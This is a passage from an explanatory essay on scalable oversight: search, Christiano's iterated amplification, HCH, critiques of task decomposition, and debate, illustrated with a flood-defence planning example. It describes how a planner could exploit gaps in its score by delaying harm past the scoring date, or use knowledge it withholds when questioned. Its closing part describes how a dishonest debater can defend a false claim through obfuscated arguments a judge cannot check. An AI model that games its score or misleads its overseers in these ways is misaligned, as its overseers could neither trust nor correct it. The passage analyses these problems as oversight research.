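Dwarkesh raised the comparison with weather, where small disturbances ruin detailed forecasts. Jang replied that Go is similar, because a single stone can change where every later stone goes, yet a network can predict the winner because many different continuations lead to the same result. He offered this as speculation outside his field, but it bears on the flood plans. An adviser doesn't need to predict the storm of 2049 to estimate how many homes will flood by 2056. It would still need thousands of finished examples to learn from, and it is unclear where those would come from.

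### Staying close to human play

Search can also make a program stronger while it still plays much as people do. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started from chess models trained only to predict human moves. The model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level in most kinds of game. When they used its own priors and values to guide a search of 50 simulations per move, the share of human moves it predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 percent. In both chess and Go, some search settings won over 90 percent of games against the model without search and still predicted human moves better.

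This is probably because good players look ahead too, so a model that copies only their first impressions misses part of how they play. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the searching models against people. But those models learned only from human games, and the rest of their strength came from using the game's rules to search ahead.

Another reason Diplomacy needs human data is that players have to cooperate, and self-play may not learn the conventions people use. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, trying to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and attacks usually need another player's support. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and have to signal through their moves. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that won't lose on average to anybody. There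 is no such guarantee when players need to cooperate, because many conventions are possible and people use only a few. DORA, an earlier agent that learned entirely from self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues built agents called Diplodocus that stay close to human play (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022). They first trained a network to imitate human players. On each turn, the agent considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players and looks one turn ahead, using a value network to estimate the value of the position that each combination leads to. It then simulates the players adjusting to one another over many rounds. Each simulated player seeks a high value but is penalized for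 departing from the human policy. The penalty is the same one used in language-model training, with a coefficient λ in place of β.

Different values of λ represent different kinds of player. If a move would raise a player's final score by 5 percentage points but people choose it a hundredth as often as the usual move, a player at λ = 0.1 still chooses it only about one-sixtieth as often, while a player at λ = 0.0001 makes it. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of habit-bound and calculating ones. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves at λ = 0.0001. The agents learned through self-play with this search, and the human anchor stayed fixed throughout.

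The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. A player's score was the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so an even split would give each player about 14 percent. The table shows selected places among the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

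| Place by rating | Player | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| 2 | Best-placed person | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| 6 | Agent trained against pure imitators of people | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The only people with higher average scores than the two Diplodocus agents had played one or two games. Three expert players judged the games without knowing the players' identities. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest player, and each picked one as the player they would most like to cooperate with. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that the agents are at least expert level, because the margins of error are too wide to show that they beat the best people. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

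DORA's result is at least as informative, because it finished in the lower half of the field despite having a simulator, a clear score and plenty of self-play. It lacked an accurate idea of what the other players would do. The flood adviser also needs to predict what people will do, because the 1,500 extra homes exist only if buyers trust the wall. If its search assumed that buyers were perfectly rational, it might conclude that nobody would move there.

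### Testing the conditions on the flood plans

Silver and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero received from people: the exact rules, the legal moves and a procedure for scoring a finished game. The rules let it work out the position after any sequence of moves. It could also finish about 19 games a second in the three-day run.

A policy can learn from consequences decades away if they can be simulated, and planners have simulators of floods. In *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues trained a policy to protect a simulated Manhattan from rising seas. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses*, the simulated planners made a decision every ten years until 2100, facing roughly 80,000 scenarios of future sea level. The score was the cost of the defences plus the estimated damage. Compared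 with earlier methods, the learned strategy lowered expected costs for sea walls by 6 to 36 percent under moderate emissions and by 9 to 77 percent under high emissions.

But those savings are in the simulator. Suppose the flood adviser's simulator holds the number of homes behind the wall at 2,000. After a million simulated futures, the adviser would estimate the wall's expected loss at 200 homes, give or take about one, when the true figure is 350. More search would reduce the random error but leave the estimate about 150 homes too low.

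Observing what happens can correct some of this. Feng and colleagues report that their strategy also handled biased sea-level projections better than conventional strategies did, which they attribute to learning from observations as they come in. A flood policy could respond in the same way to a count of the homes every ten years, provided that its designers had included both the count and possible responses to it.

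Search is also limited by its list of legal moves. If the list contains only a wall and a floodplain, search will never find a wall with a lasting ban on new homes behind it unless someone adds that option to the tree. If the ban held, the expected loss would stay at 200 homes, lower than under either original plan. Letting the adviser propose anything it can write down doesn't obviously solve the problem. Jang points out that a language model will almost never produce the same continuation twice, so the visit counts used in the selection formula provide very little information.

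Winning at Go is exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, and nothing that happens after the game can change the result. A score based on the number of flooded homes leaves out the farmers, and a search would exploit any such gap. Whether search can keep to what people want is a separate problem. The town also continues to exist after the thirty years. A policy scored in 2056 gets no credit for preventing a flood in 2057, and can score well by delaying a flood until then.

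*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 essay by Christiano, compares AlphaGo Zero to his own proposal. Under a later repost, a commenter objected that tree search works because games eventually end with a winner, which stops the move predictions from drifting away from reality. The commenter had misread part of the proposal, but Christiano accepted this point and called AlphaGo Zero "better-grounded" than his scheme in general. A later reply explained the difference by noting that even two players making random moves produce a winner, so a simulated game always contains some information that didn't come from the players' own opinions.

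Real towns can't supply that information fast enough. If 500 towns at a time tried the adviser's plans for thirty years each, 4.9 million trials would take 294,000 years. Simulated towns finish quickly, and every run ends with a definite number of flooded homes. But while a simulated game of Go has the same rules as a real one, the simulated flood count depends on what the modellers believed about rivers and buyers. If they never thought of the new homes, every run will leave those homes out of the count.

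## Capability amplification: many copies of a weak reasoner working together

Christiano's proposal keeps the loop that trained AlphaGo Zero but replaces tree search with a group of reasoners who divide a problem among themselves. The standard for the group's work is the judgement people use to divide the problem and combine the answers, and there is no final score to correct it against.

### From a policy A to a better policy A⁺

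Christiano began with the problem that good behaviour is hard to define for a system that should outdo people. Copying people sets the standard too low, and a simple goal such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down leaves out nearly everything else people want. He suggested defining an improvement instead. Given a policy A, *capability amplification* uses A many times to build a policy A⁺ that people prefer to A.

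A⁺ is whatever process people can run within a time limit, using copies of A, their own thinking and any other tools. For concreteness, Christiano allowed one day and assumed that A takes one second to run, which permits 86,400 runs one after another and more in parallel. "At least as good" means that people would be at least as happy with one policy as with the other in any situation they think might arise. A⁺ can use enormously more time and computation than A, and most of the hope for amplification depends on this, since a weak helper by itself doesn't make a hard problem much easier.

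His example uses a twenty-second time limit and the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A replies that it doesn't know. The person then asks how to measure solubility, and A says to measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. Asked how much of each dissolves in a litre, A says 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person divides 2,000 by 360, gets about 5.6, and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. A already had both figures, but the person had to work out how to use them.

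Splitting a question into smaller ones that can be answered separately is called *decomposition*. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, decompose a question much like the choice between the flood plans: which of two designs for a city's public transport is better, when data on results arrive only after ten years. They split it into usefulness, cost and risks, then split those again, down to questions such as which comparable projects exist and what they cost. The flood question might divide like this:

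- What is the chance that the wall fails within thirty years? Ten percent.
- How many homes will stand behind it if it does?
  - How many stand there today? 2,000.
  - What do people do differently once a town has a wall? Buyers feel safe, and builders follow the buyers.
  - How many homes did similar towns add behind their walls? About 1,500.
- How many homes can the town expect to flood under the floodplain plan? 250.
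- Who else does each plan affect? The floodplain plan moves thirty farming families.

The person combines the first two answers, gets 350 flooded homes for the wall, and recommends the floodplain. Asking what people do differently once the wall exists changed the recommendation. Someone could ask that question without knowing anything about floods, and could also ask it about a road, a tax or a medicine. So a person who has never thought of homes behind a flood wall might still think of them by working through a general checklist. But A has to know about similar towns or be able to look them up. If it wrongly answers that those towns added no homes, the calculation goes back to 200 flooded homes and the group recommends the wall.

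Weighing the farming families against flooded homes takes a value judgement. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such judgements from the way people combine the answers, while it also learns to make better forecasts.

Christiano sketched several ways to organise the copies. In the simplest, one copy writes a hint for another, which gives the pair twice as long to think. In a more flexible version, a leader creates and questions copies, which can create more copies themselves. Their messages can contain pointers to other copies, so one copy can pass on a body of work too large for any of them to read. The most general version adds a shared memory and lets every copy run programs on it. A flood adviser built this way could store forty towns' building records and count the homes with a program, without any copy reading all the records.

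### What repeated amplification can reach

A single amplification may help only a little, so what matters is how far a series of them can go. Christiano writes A ⪰ B when A is at least as good as B. A policy C is *reachable* from A if

A⁺ ⪰ C

or if there is some intermediate policy B such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. In other words, a chain of policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next. The chain can begin with a policy that does nothing at all. Its amplification is whatever people can do from scratch.

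The definition allows the next policy to be worse than the amplified policy it copies, which is useful because copying usually loses some ability. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, they still provide a useful training signal. If that gain held in every round and copying lost nothing, ability would grow tenfold in about 24 rounds. If copying lost 5 percent each time, the net gain would be 4.5 percent per round, and the same growth would take about 52 rounds. If copying lost 10 percent, each round would multiply ability by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the system would slowly get worse.

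Progress can also stop at some level. An *obstruction* divides policies into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the higher group. Suppose we score policies from 0 to 100 and a procedure turns a policy that scores x into one that scores 30 + x/2. Starting from zero, the scores are 30, 45, 52.5, 56.25 and so on, approaching 60 but never reaching it. An obstruction applies to a particular amplification procedure, so a different procedure, such as one that adds a shared memory, might get past 60. Christiano wanted researchers to look for both obstructions and procedures that overcome them.

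This makes the argument that learning from people limits a system to human foresight more precise. It amounts to the claim that human foresight is an obstruction however reasoners of human ability are organised. Showing that one person would overlook the new homes does not establish this.

### The limit of endless amplification

Christiano also described an ideal case, which he named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end.

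Under some mathematical assumptions, repeatedly amplifying the do-nothing policy leads to a limit very similar to HCH. The first amplification is a person working alone with some tools. The second is a person who can consult the first arrangement, and the third is a person who can consult the second. Each stage can therefore be described as a large arrangement of people and tools with no AI in it. No computer could run the limit, but its description is short, and the procedure can't do anything the limit can't, however long training continues. Researchers can therefore look for what the method can't do before anyone builds it.

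In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano's post about the idea, readers asked how the consulting ever ends. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody does any work. The consulting ends if he answers what he can, splits the rest into smaller questions, and passes on only those. Another reader pointed out that the definition may have several solutions, including a strange one in which the machine returns a message that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same message. Christiano agreed that many solutions can fit the definition when questions don't keep getting smaller. He said somebody would have to rule out a bad one and shouldn't count on the method to avoid it.

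A reader also asked what a finite version could achieve with ten levels, if each person could ask ten questions and had one day to think. That adds up to 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million person-years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass one another pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

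### How distillation removes the cost

Much smaller trees are already impractical. Suppose each question leads to five others, and each task of splitting or answering a question takes an hour. With six levels below the first, the tree contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 tasks

which would take one person about nine years at forty hours a week.

| Levels below the first question | Tasks | Time for one person |
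|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 31 hours |
| 4 | 781 | 20 weeks |
| 6 | 19,531 | 9 years |
| 8 | 488,281 | 235 years |
| 10 | 12,207,031 | 5,900 years |

Distillation avoids having to run the tree again for each new question. A model learns to predict the answer that a person and several helpers would give, and can then stand in for that whole group as a single helper. *Iterated amplification* alternates the two operations:

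1. Train a model to answer questions as a person working alone would.
2. Give a person a new question and several copies of the current model. The person splits up the question, the copies answer the parts, and the person combines their answers.
3. Record the question and the final answer, and repeat this for many questions.
4. Train a new model to go straight from each question to its final answer, without the steps in between.
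5. Use copies of the new model as the helpers, and return to step 2.

With five helpers, the model after one round imitates a group that does six tasks. If it copies well each time, it imitates a group that does 31 tasks after two rounds and all 19,531 tasks in the full tree after six. The person in step 2 never does more than one task per question, because the model's quick answers replace the work of everyone lower in the tree. If each stage needed 1,000 training answers at an hour each, the initial training and six rounds would take 7,000 hours of human work, about a third of the work of answering one question with the full tree. Afterwards, the model could answer any number of questions immediately.

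OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, described the intended result as a fully automated system that can solve tasks with many parts, even though training began with no direct signal for them. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano said he hoped the overseer would always stay smarter than the AI in training, because the overseer has several copies of that AI to help. The copies can also take over more of the coordination as training goes on. By the end, the human does very little, and a group of AIs effectively oversees its successor.

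### Why the result might exceed human level

How well people foresee consequences depends on how long they have to think, though the simple argument treats this ability as fixed. An engineer with an hour to forecast a wall's effects might count the homes on the map. With several centuries, a library and a computer, the engineer could read the history of every town that ever built a wall and check the forecast in a dozen ways. Christiano was fairly optimistic that a person who thought for long enough could reach what we would now call superhuman performance. If so, a model trained to give that person's eventual answer immediately would exceed what any living person can do, while still imitating a human.

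It seems hard to deny that centuries of thought would improve many forecasts, especially where people already have the relevant facts but haven't put them together. But nobody can work out by thought alone how many homes builders will add. With enough thought, the engineer could realize that this question needs asking and decide which towns to look at, but somebody would still need the records.

The harder step is replacing one person who thinks for centuries with a tree of people who each think for an hour, because nobody in the tree studies a subject for years. An engineer who works with one river for a decade learns things about it that they may not be able to explain in a note to a successor. Supporters hope that using many people can make up for this. If a business owner could draft a good contract after studying the law for a year, then perhaps a vast number of copies of the owner,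 each reading a little, could draft one as good. This may work for contracts, because people can examine the clauses one at a time, but work less well for subjects where understanding any part requires understanding the whole.

Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals by a wide margin despite office politics and conflicting interests. Copies of a model trained only to answer the question they are given should have less of both problems. They can also work one after another on tasks that don't split into parallel parts, and the group's inefficiency doesn't matter if its answers are better than a single copy's. The comparison is reasonable evidence that amplification can work for the first few steps. It is weaker evidence that amplification can match centuries of thought, because organisations contain people who have spent years learning their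 jobs.

### Rewarding long-range decisions before the outcome

In the setup described so far, the model learns by copying the group's answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead train the model by reinforcement learning, using the group's ratings of the model's answers as the reward.

If the adviser proposes the wall, the overseer asks copies of the current model the questions listed earlier, learns about the extra homes and gives the plan a low rating. Training can use that rating the same afternoon instead of in 2056. As in MONA, the overseer rates the plan before it has any results, so the adviser can't improve the rating by delaying building permits.

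Without help, the overseer often has only bad options. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and hope the argument is right, or refuse and permanently give up whatever benefits lie beyond human understanding. Assistants who break the argument into parts that a person can check might give the overseer a better option.

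In a simple version that Christiano has described, one network both proposes plans and answers questions about them. A person who has help in evaluating a plan's consequences sets the reward for that plan. This person can ask the network, for example, what will happen to the temperature in a room if someone turns on a machine. A person with similar help compares possible answers, and training rewards the more accurate ones.

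The planner might learn to plan ten years ahead while the assistants can judge a plan's effects over only one. It could then propose a plan that looks excellent in the first year but causes harm in the eighth. Christiano asks how the planner could have acquired that ability without observing the results of ten-year plans. Perhaps it learned to reason from known facts, or to apply a one-year forecasting method ten times in a row. The assistants learn from the same data and share the same network, so they could presumably learn the same thing.

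He worried more about knowledge that the network uses for planning but not for answering. The network might have learned from house prices that walls attract builders, and choose plans that depend on this, yet still answer "2,000" when the overseer asks how many homes will stand behind the wall. The overseer could not tell from the answer that the network had learned about this effect.

Christiano's reply counters the claim that the planner must become more capable than its assistants, but it doesn't show that either can predict consequences thirty years ahead. If both overlook the same consequence, the reward is wrong in the same direction every time, which does more harm than large random errors. He said on the podcast that a person judging debates between AIs could be wrong at random 40 percent of the time and still be fine, because random errors average out and consistent biases don't.

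### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop works at all when no outside score guides it. They used five small computing problems, each with a set of facts and questions about them. They replaced the person with a simple program, H, that splits each question into smaller ones and combines the answers. H could also look up single facts, such as whether two points in a network are connected, and always received the correct answer.

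| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after repeating the same shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
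| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64? | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all six-digit binary strings matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

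For example, to find where an item ends up after thirteen shuffles, H asks the model, X, where it is after six, then where the item in that position goes after six more, and looks up the last shuffle. At first X answers at random, so H's answer is worthless. But for two or three shuffles H only needs to look up facts, so X can learn those answers first. Then X can help H with four to seven shuffles and learn those, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to sixty-three, with H never splitting a question more than once in a round of training.

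To avoid calling H every time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to imitate how H splits questions and combines the answers, and used it to produce most of the training answers. They began with small versions of each problem and moved to harder ones whenever X predicted at least 85 percent of its training answers correctly. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, with the same gradual increase in difficulty.

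Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, though it took somewhat more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called H between 6,000 and 24,000 times. If each call to H took an hour of a person's time, as in the flood tree, 24,000 calls would be expensive but feasible, unlike tens of millions. In the shuffling task, X was always a little less accurate than the group it was copying, and the group was a little less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier ones the group relied on. These losses stayed small enough for learning to continue.

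X also answered in a single pass, without splitting the task into parts. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may have learned to solve a task quite differently from H. A group's awkward procedure can therefore provide training answers without the finished model having to follow that procedure.

On these tasks, the model didn't drift into nonsense, though it easily could have, since it learned from groups of its own copies and nobody checked the final answers. But H always split questions in a way that gives the right answer, and every line of questions ended in an exact fact. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The flood tree, by contrast, ends in guesses about builders, and the overseer has no program for choosing which questions to ask. The training questions also have to include every kind of sub-question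 that comes up, which was easy to arrange for shuffles but would be a serious design problem for town planning.

### Amplifying weak models in 2026

Language models have made it possible to measure amplification on harder work, though usually in a simpler form. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same task several times and used further model calls to choose the best attempt. Some of these calls acted as critics that could reject an attempt, and others compared the remaining attempts in pairs. The method combines several model calls, but it doesn't divide the task among them.

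The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks scored by hidden tests. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0 percent of them in one attempt. When it made eight attempts at each task, at least one was correct on 79.0 percent of the tasks, and the judges, who couldn't see the hidden tests, chose a correct one on 76.4 percent. Their choices added 9.4 of the 12 percentage points that perfect selection would have added.

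| Test | One attempt | Attempt chosen by the judges | Any attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| Harder problems from the MATH set | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Formal proofs (miniF2F-hard) | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% |

The gain on formal proofs could be due to chance, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues acknowledge. The software result is firmer. There, the small model matched the published score of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, at a similar cost of about a dollar per task. The cost comparison is rough because the two systems ran under different conditions.

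In their analysis, success requires that at least one attempt is good and that the judges recognise it. Individual judgements can be unreliable, because repeating them reduces the error. If a judge prefers the better of two attempts 60 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 comparisons is right about 98 percent of the time. But judging can't help when every attempt is bad. In the software test, 89 percent of the remaining failures were tasks on which none of the eight attempts passed. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised the share of tasks with a correct attempt only from 79.0 to 79.2 percent.

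That ceiling applies to repeating whole attempts. Decomposition is supposed to get past it by producing answers that no single copy would give. Sunkaraneni and colleagues didn't test this, because their judges chose among finished patches. They also kept the models fixed. Training GPT-5.4 nano on the chosen patches would be one round of distillation, and repeating the process would show whether the gains build up or stop after the first round.

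Another test used a fixed set of attempts from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only what the judges could see. With access to the rest of the project's code, the judges raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0 to 69.6 percent. In other cases, a poor judge did worse than a simple rule of thumb, or chose worse answers than the model gave without any selection. An overseer with ten assistants would probably also benefit from more context, such as the building records of towns with older walls.

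## Where dividing a problem into pieces breaks down

Dividing a problem takes context away from whoever works on the pieces. Someone counting the homes that forty towns added behind their flood walls may never learn that a choice between two flood plans depends on the count. For amplification to work, the separate answers must still combine into a good decision. Christiano and his critics have described several kinds of problem where they might not.

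### Ideas too large for one worker

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky imagined clever workers who each live for one day. They start out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. The method uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how its slope changes as the network's parameters change. It does this without writing out the full table of curvatures (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

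Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because nothing in everyday life resembles it. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to use it. The only way he could see for the workers to succeed was to follow written rules that amounted to running a much smarter program, like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine" (a simple abstract computer). None of them would understand what the program was doing, so their good intentions wouldn't guide it.

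Christiano had raised a similar case in 2016. Suppose people who have never seen calculus each get one day to help write a very good textbook about general relativity. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still have to write correct sentences about it. He thought this sounded like a hard problem.

In his replies to Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano argued that people can distribute any knowledge they can write down formally. One worker can keep track of one condition that a theory must satisfy, and another worker a second condition, without either understanding the whole theory. Intuition would then only be a faster way to reach conclusions that workers could also reach by following formal rules. This seems right for using calculus, since a worker can apply the rule for differentiating a product without knowing what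 a derivative is. It is less convincing for inventing calculus, when nobody has written the rules yet. Christiano suggested that workers could search through many candidate ideas instead of relying on a flash of insight, but they would then need a reliable way to evaluate the candidates.

The time each worker has may matter more than the number of workers. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could really fail to match one scientist working for a year. Alex Zhu, who questioned the proposal in the comments, thought they could probably match it. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their total working time would be almost 10,000 times as long.

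The difference is the time a newcomer needs to catch up. If reading the notes left by earlier workers takes two days, a worker with a week has five days to add something, while a worker with ten minutes can't even finish reading. The notes also grow, and once they take seven days to read, workers with a week stop making progress too, unless somebody finds a shorter way to explain them.

Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives two replies. The first is that the workers can store what they learn in a shared memory and act like ants in a colony, although Zhu said he was still confused about how this would work in detail. The second is that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones, so a person above some threshold of ability can reach any insight with enough time.

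Zhu supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. If each drop of 20 IQ points makes the work take 100 times as long, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The calculation assumes that extra time can always make up for less ability. Yudkowsky suspected that at some level it can't, and wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

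Christiano expected experiments to settle this. In 2018, he thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces, and that if so, good demonstrations would follow within a year or two. Two years later, he reported reasonable progress on some physics questions he considered easier, but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

### Knowledge that exists only as intuition

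Some knowledge can't be split up, as Christiano showed with an artificial example. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible sequence of binary digits. The only way to find a sequence's value is to read the sequence to the person at one digit per second and have the person answer. The person can hear 86,400 digits in a day. If each copy of the person lives for one day, no number of copies can find the value for a sequence of 86,401 digits, because the values for shorter sequences give no information about it.

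Some skills, such as an engineer's feel for a river, may exist only in the connections of a trained brain. Christiano accepted that dividing up the task can't recover such a skill, so the workers have to learn it again from scratch. He didn't count this as a failure when the skill came from experience of the world, since he had never expected amplification to supply facts without observation. He cared about whether the workers could learn from new data as well as any other system could.

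Translation, for example, is hard to divide into pieces because speakers follow rules of their language that they can't state. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano answers that workers will probably have to rely on some regularities, such as X usually leading to Y, without breaking them down further.

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Zhu asked whether HCH, Christiano's idealized case of a person who can consult unlimited copies of himself, could match the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and often couldn't explain how he had found them. Zhu thought explicit step-by-step reasoning could verify the results, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them, but he doubted it could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to them.

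In a famous story, a friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the friend asked for n and x. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every problem of this type. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had only asked himself which one.

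Much of this can be written as small steps. The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives

n(n + 1)/2 = x²

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. If a and x solve a² − 8x² = 1, so do 3a + 8x and a + 3x. Starting from a = 3 and x = 1, the pairs are (3, 1), (17, 6), (99, 35) and (577, 204). The last pair gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range. A worker could do any one of these steps without knowing about the street.

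In this case, the flash of insight was less mysterious than it sounds, because a mathematician who knew Pell's equation well might recognise it within a minute. But somebody still has to think of multiplying by 8, and even though short steps exist, workers might not find them without knowing the answer. Wei Dai, replying to Zhu, thought that to match an AI that reasoned like Ramanujan, HCH would have to work out how the AI's reasoning worked and copy it. He expected that the computation needed to do this could easily grow faster than the AI's own.

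The workers could also use an intuition without understanding it, if it has a good record. If 3,000 of Ramanujan's claims are correct, they can reasonably give the next one a high probability. An engineer who senses where a river will flood can build up a similar record over twenty winters, but nobody can build one for predictions of a wall's effects over thirty years.

### Errors that add up

Even when a problem divides well, a large tree has many places where an error can occur. The flood tree with six levels below the first question contains 19,531 tasks. If each has a 1 percent chance of error, independent of the others, about 195 will be wrong. The chance that all are right is 0.99 raised to the power 19,531, or about 1 in 10⁸⁵.

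Having several copies attempt each task and taking the majority answer removes most of these errors. With five attempts, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 tasks, which reduces the expected number of wrong tasks from 195 to about 0.2.

| Attempts per task | Total attempts | Expected wrong tasks | Chance that every task is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,531 | 195 | about 1 in 10⁸⁵ |
| 3 | 58,593 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
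| 5 | 97,655 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 7 | 136,717 | 0.007 | 99% |

Zhu's FAQ calls this reliability amplification and lists it among the things Christiano's plan needs. Five times the work is enough to reduce the expected errors by a factor of about 1,000.

A wrong answer to one question doesn't always spoil the answer that depends on it. Suppose each question depends on five others, and each wrong sub-answer has a 10 percent chance of spoiling the result. Each level then inherits at most half the error rate of the level below and adds 1 percent of its own, so the final answer has at most a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong sub-answer has a 30 percent chance of spoiling the result, errors can grow by half at every level, and the limit rises to 32 percent. A tree is therefore much safer when its parts support one another than when every part has to be correct.

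Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but copies of one model will often make the same mistake. If every copy gives the same wrong answer on 0.1 percent of tasks, about 20 tasks will be wrong no matter how many copies attempt each one. The same question may also come up in many branches, and the model will then repeat its mistake in each.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the person at the top of the tree depends on the copies to summarise the information and predict what each policy will do, so the copies can influence almost any decision. A bias they all share is enough to mislead the person, even if they don't conspire.

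Using different models, or having copies of a model consult different records, should make some errors less alike. Having one copy argue against another's answer might also help, because that involves looking for what the other copy missed.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *debate*, two AIs defend opposing answers to a question before a human judge. When one divides its argument into parts, the other chooses a part to dispute, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. In the flood tree, the judge would follow a single path of seven tasks instead of checking all 19,531. Debate works only if the honest debater can tell which part is wrong.

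*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. To qualify, judges had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but get at least one easy physics problem wrong. They could therefore follow an argument but usually didn't know the answer beforehand.

Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that claim. With AI debaters, a copy saved at that point could answer instead. But the researchers found no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the false step.

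Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none, and support this by claiming that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. Whichever half the honest debater chooses, the dishonest one can divide it again.

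Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The debater picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way with a new uncertain claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of them false, and a judge who checks 100 at random has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it.

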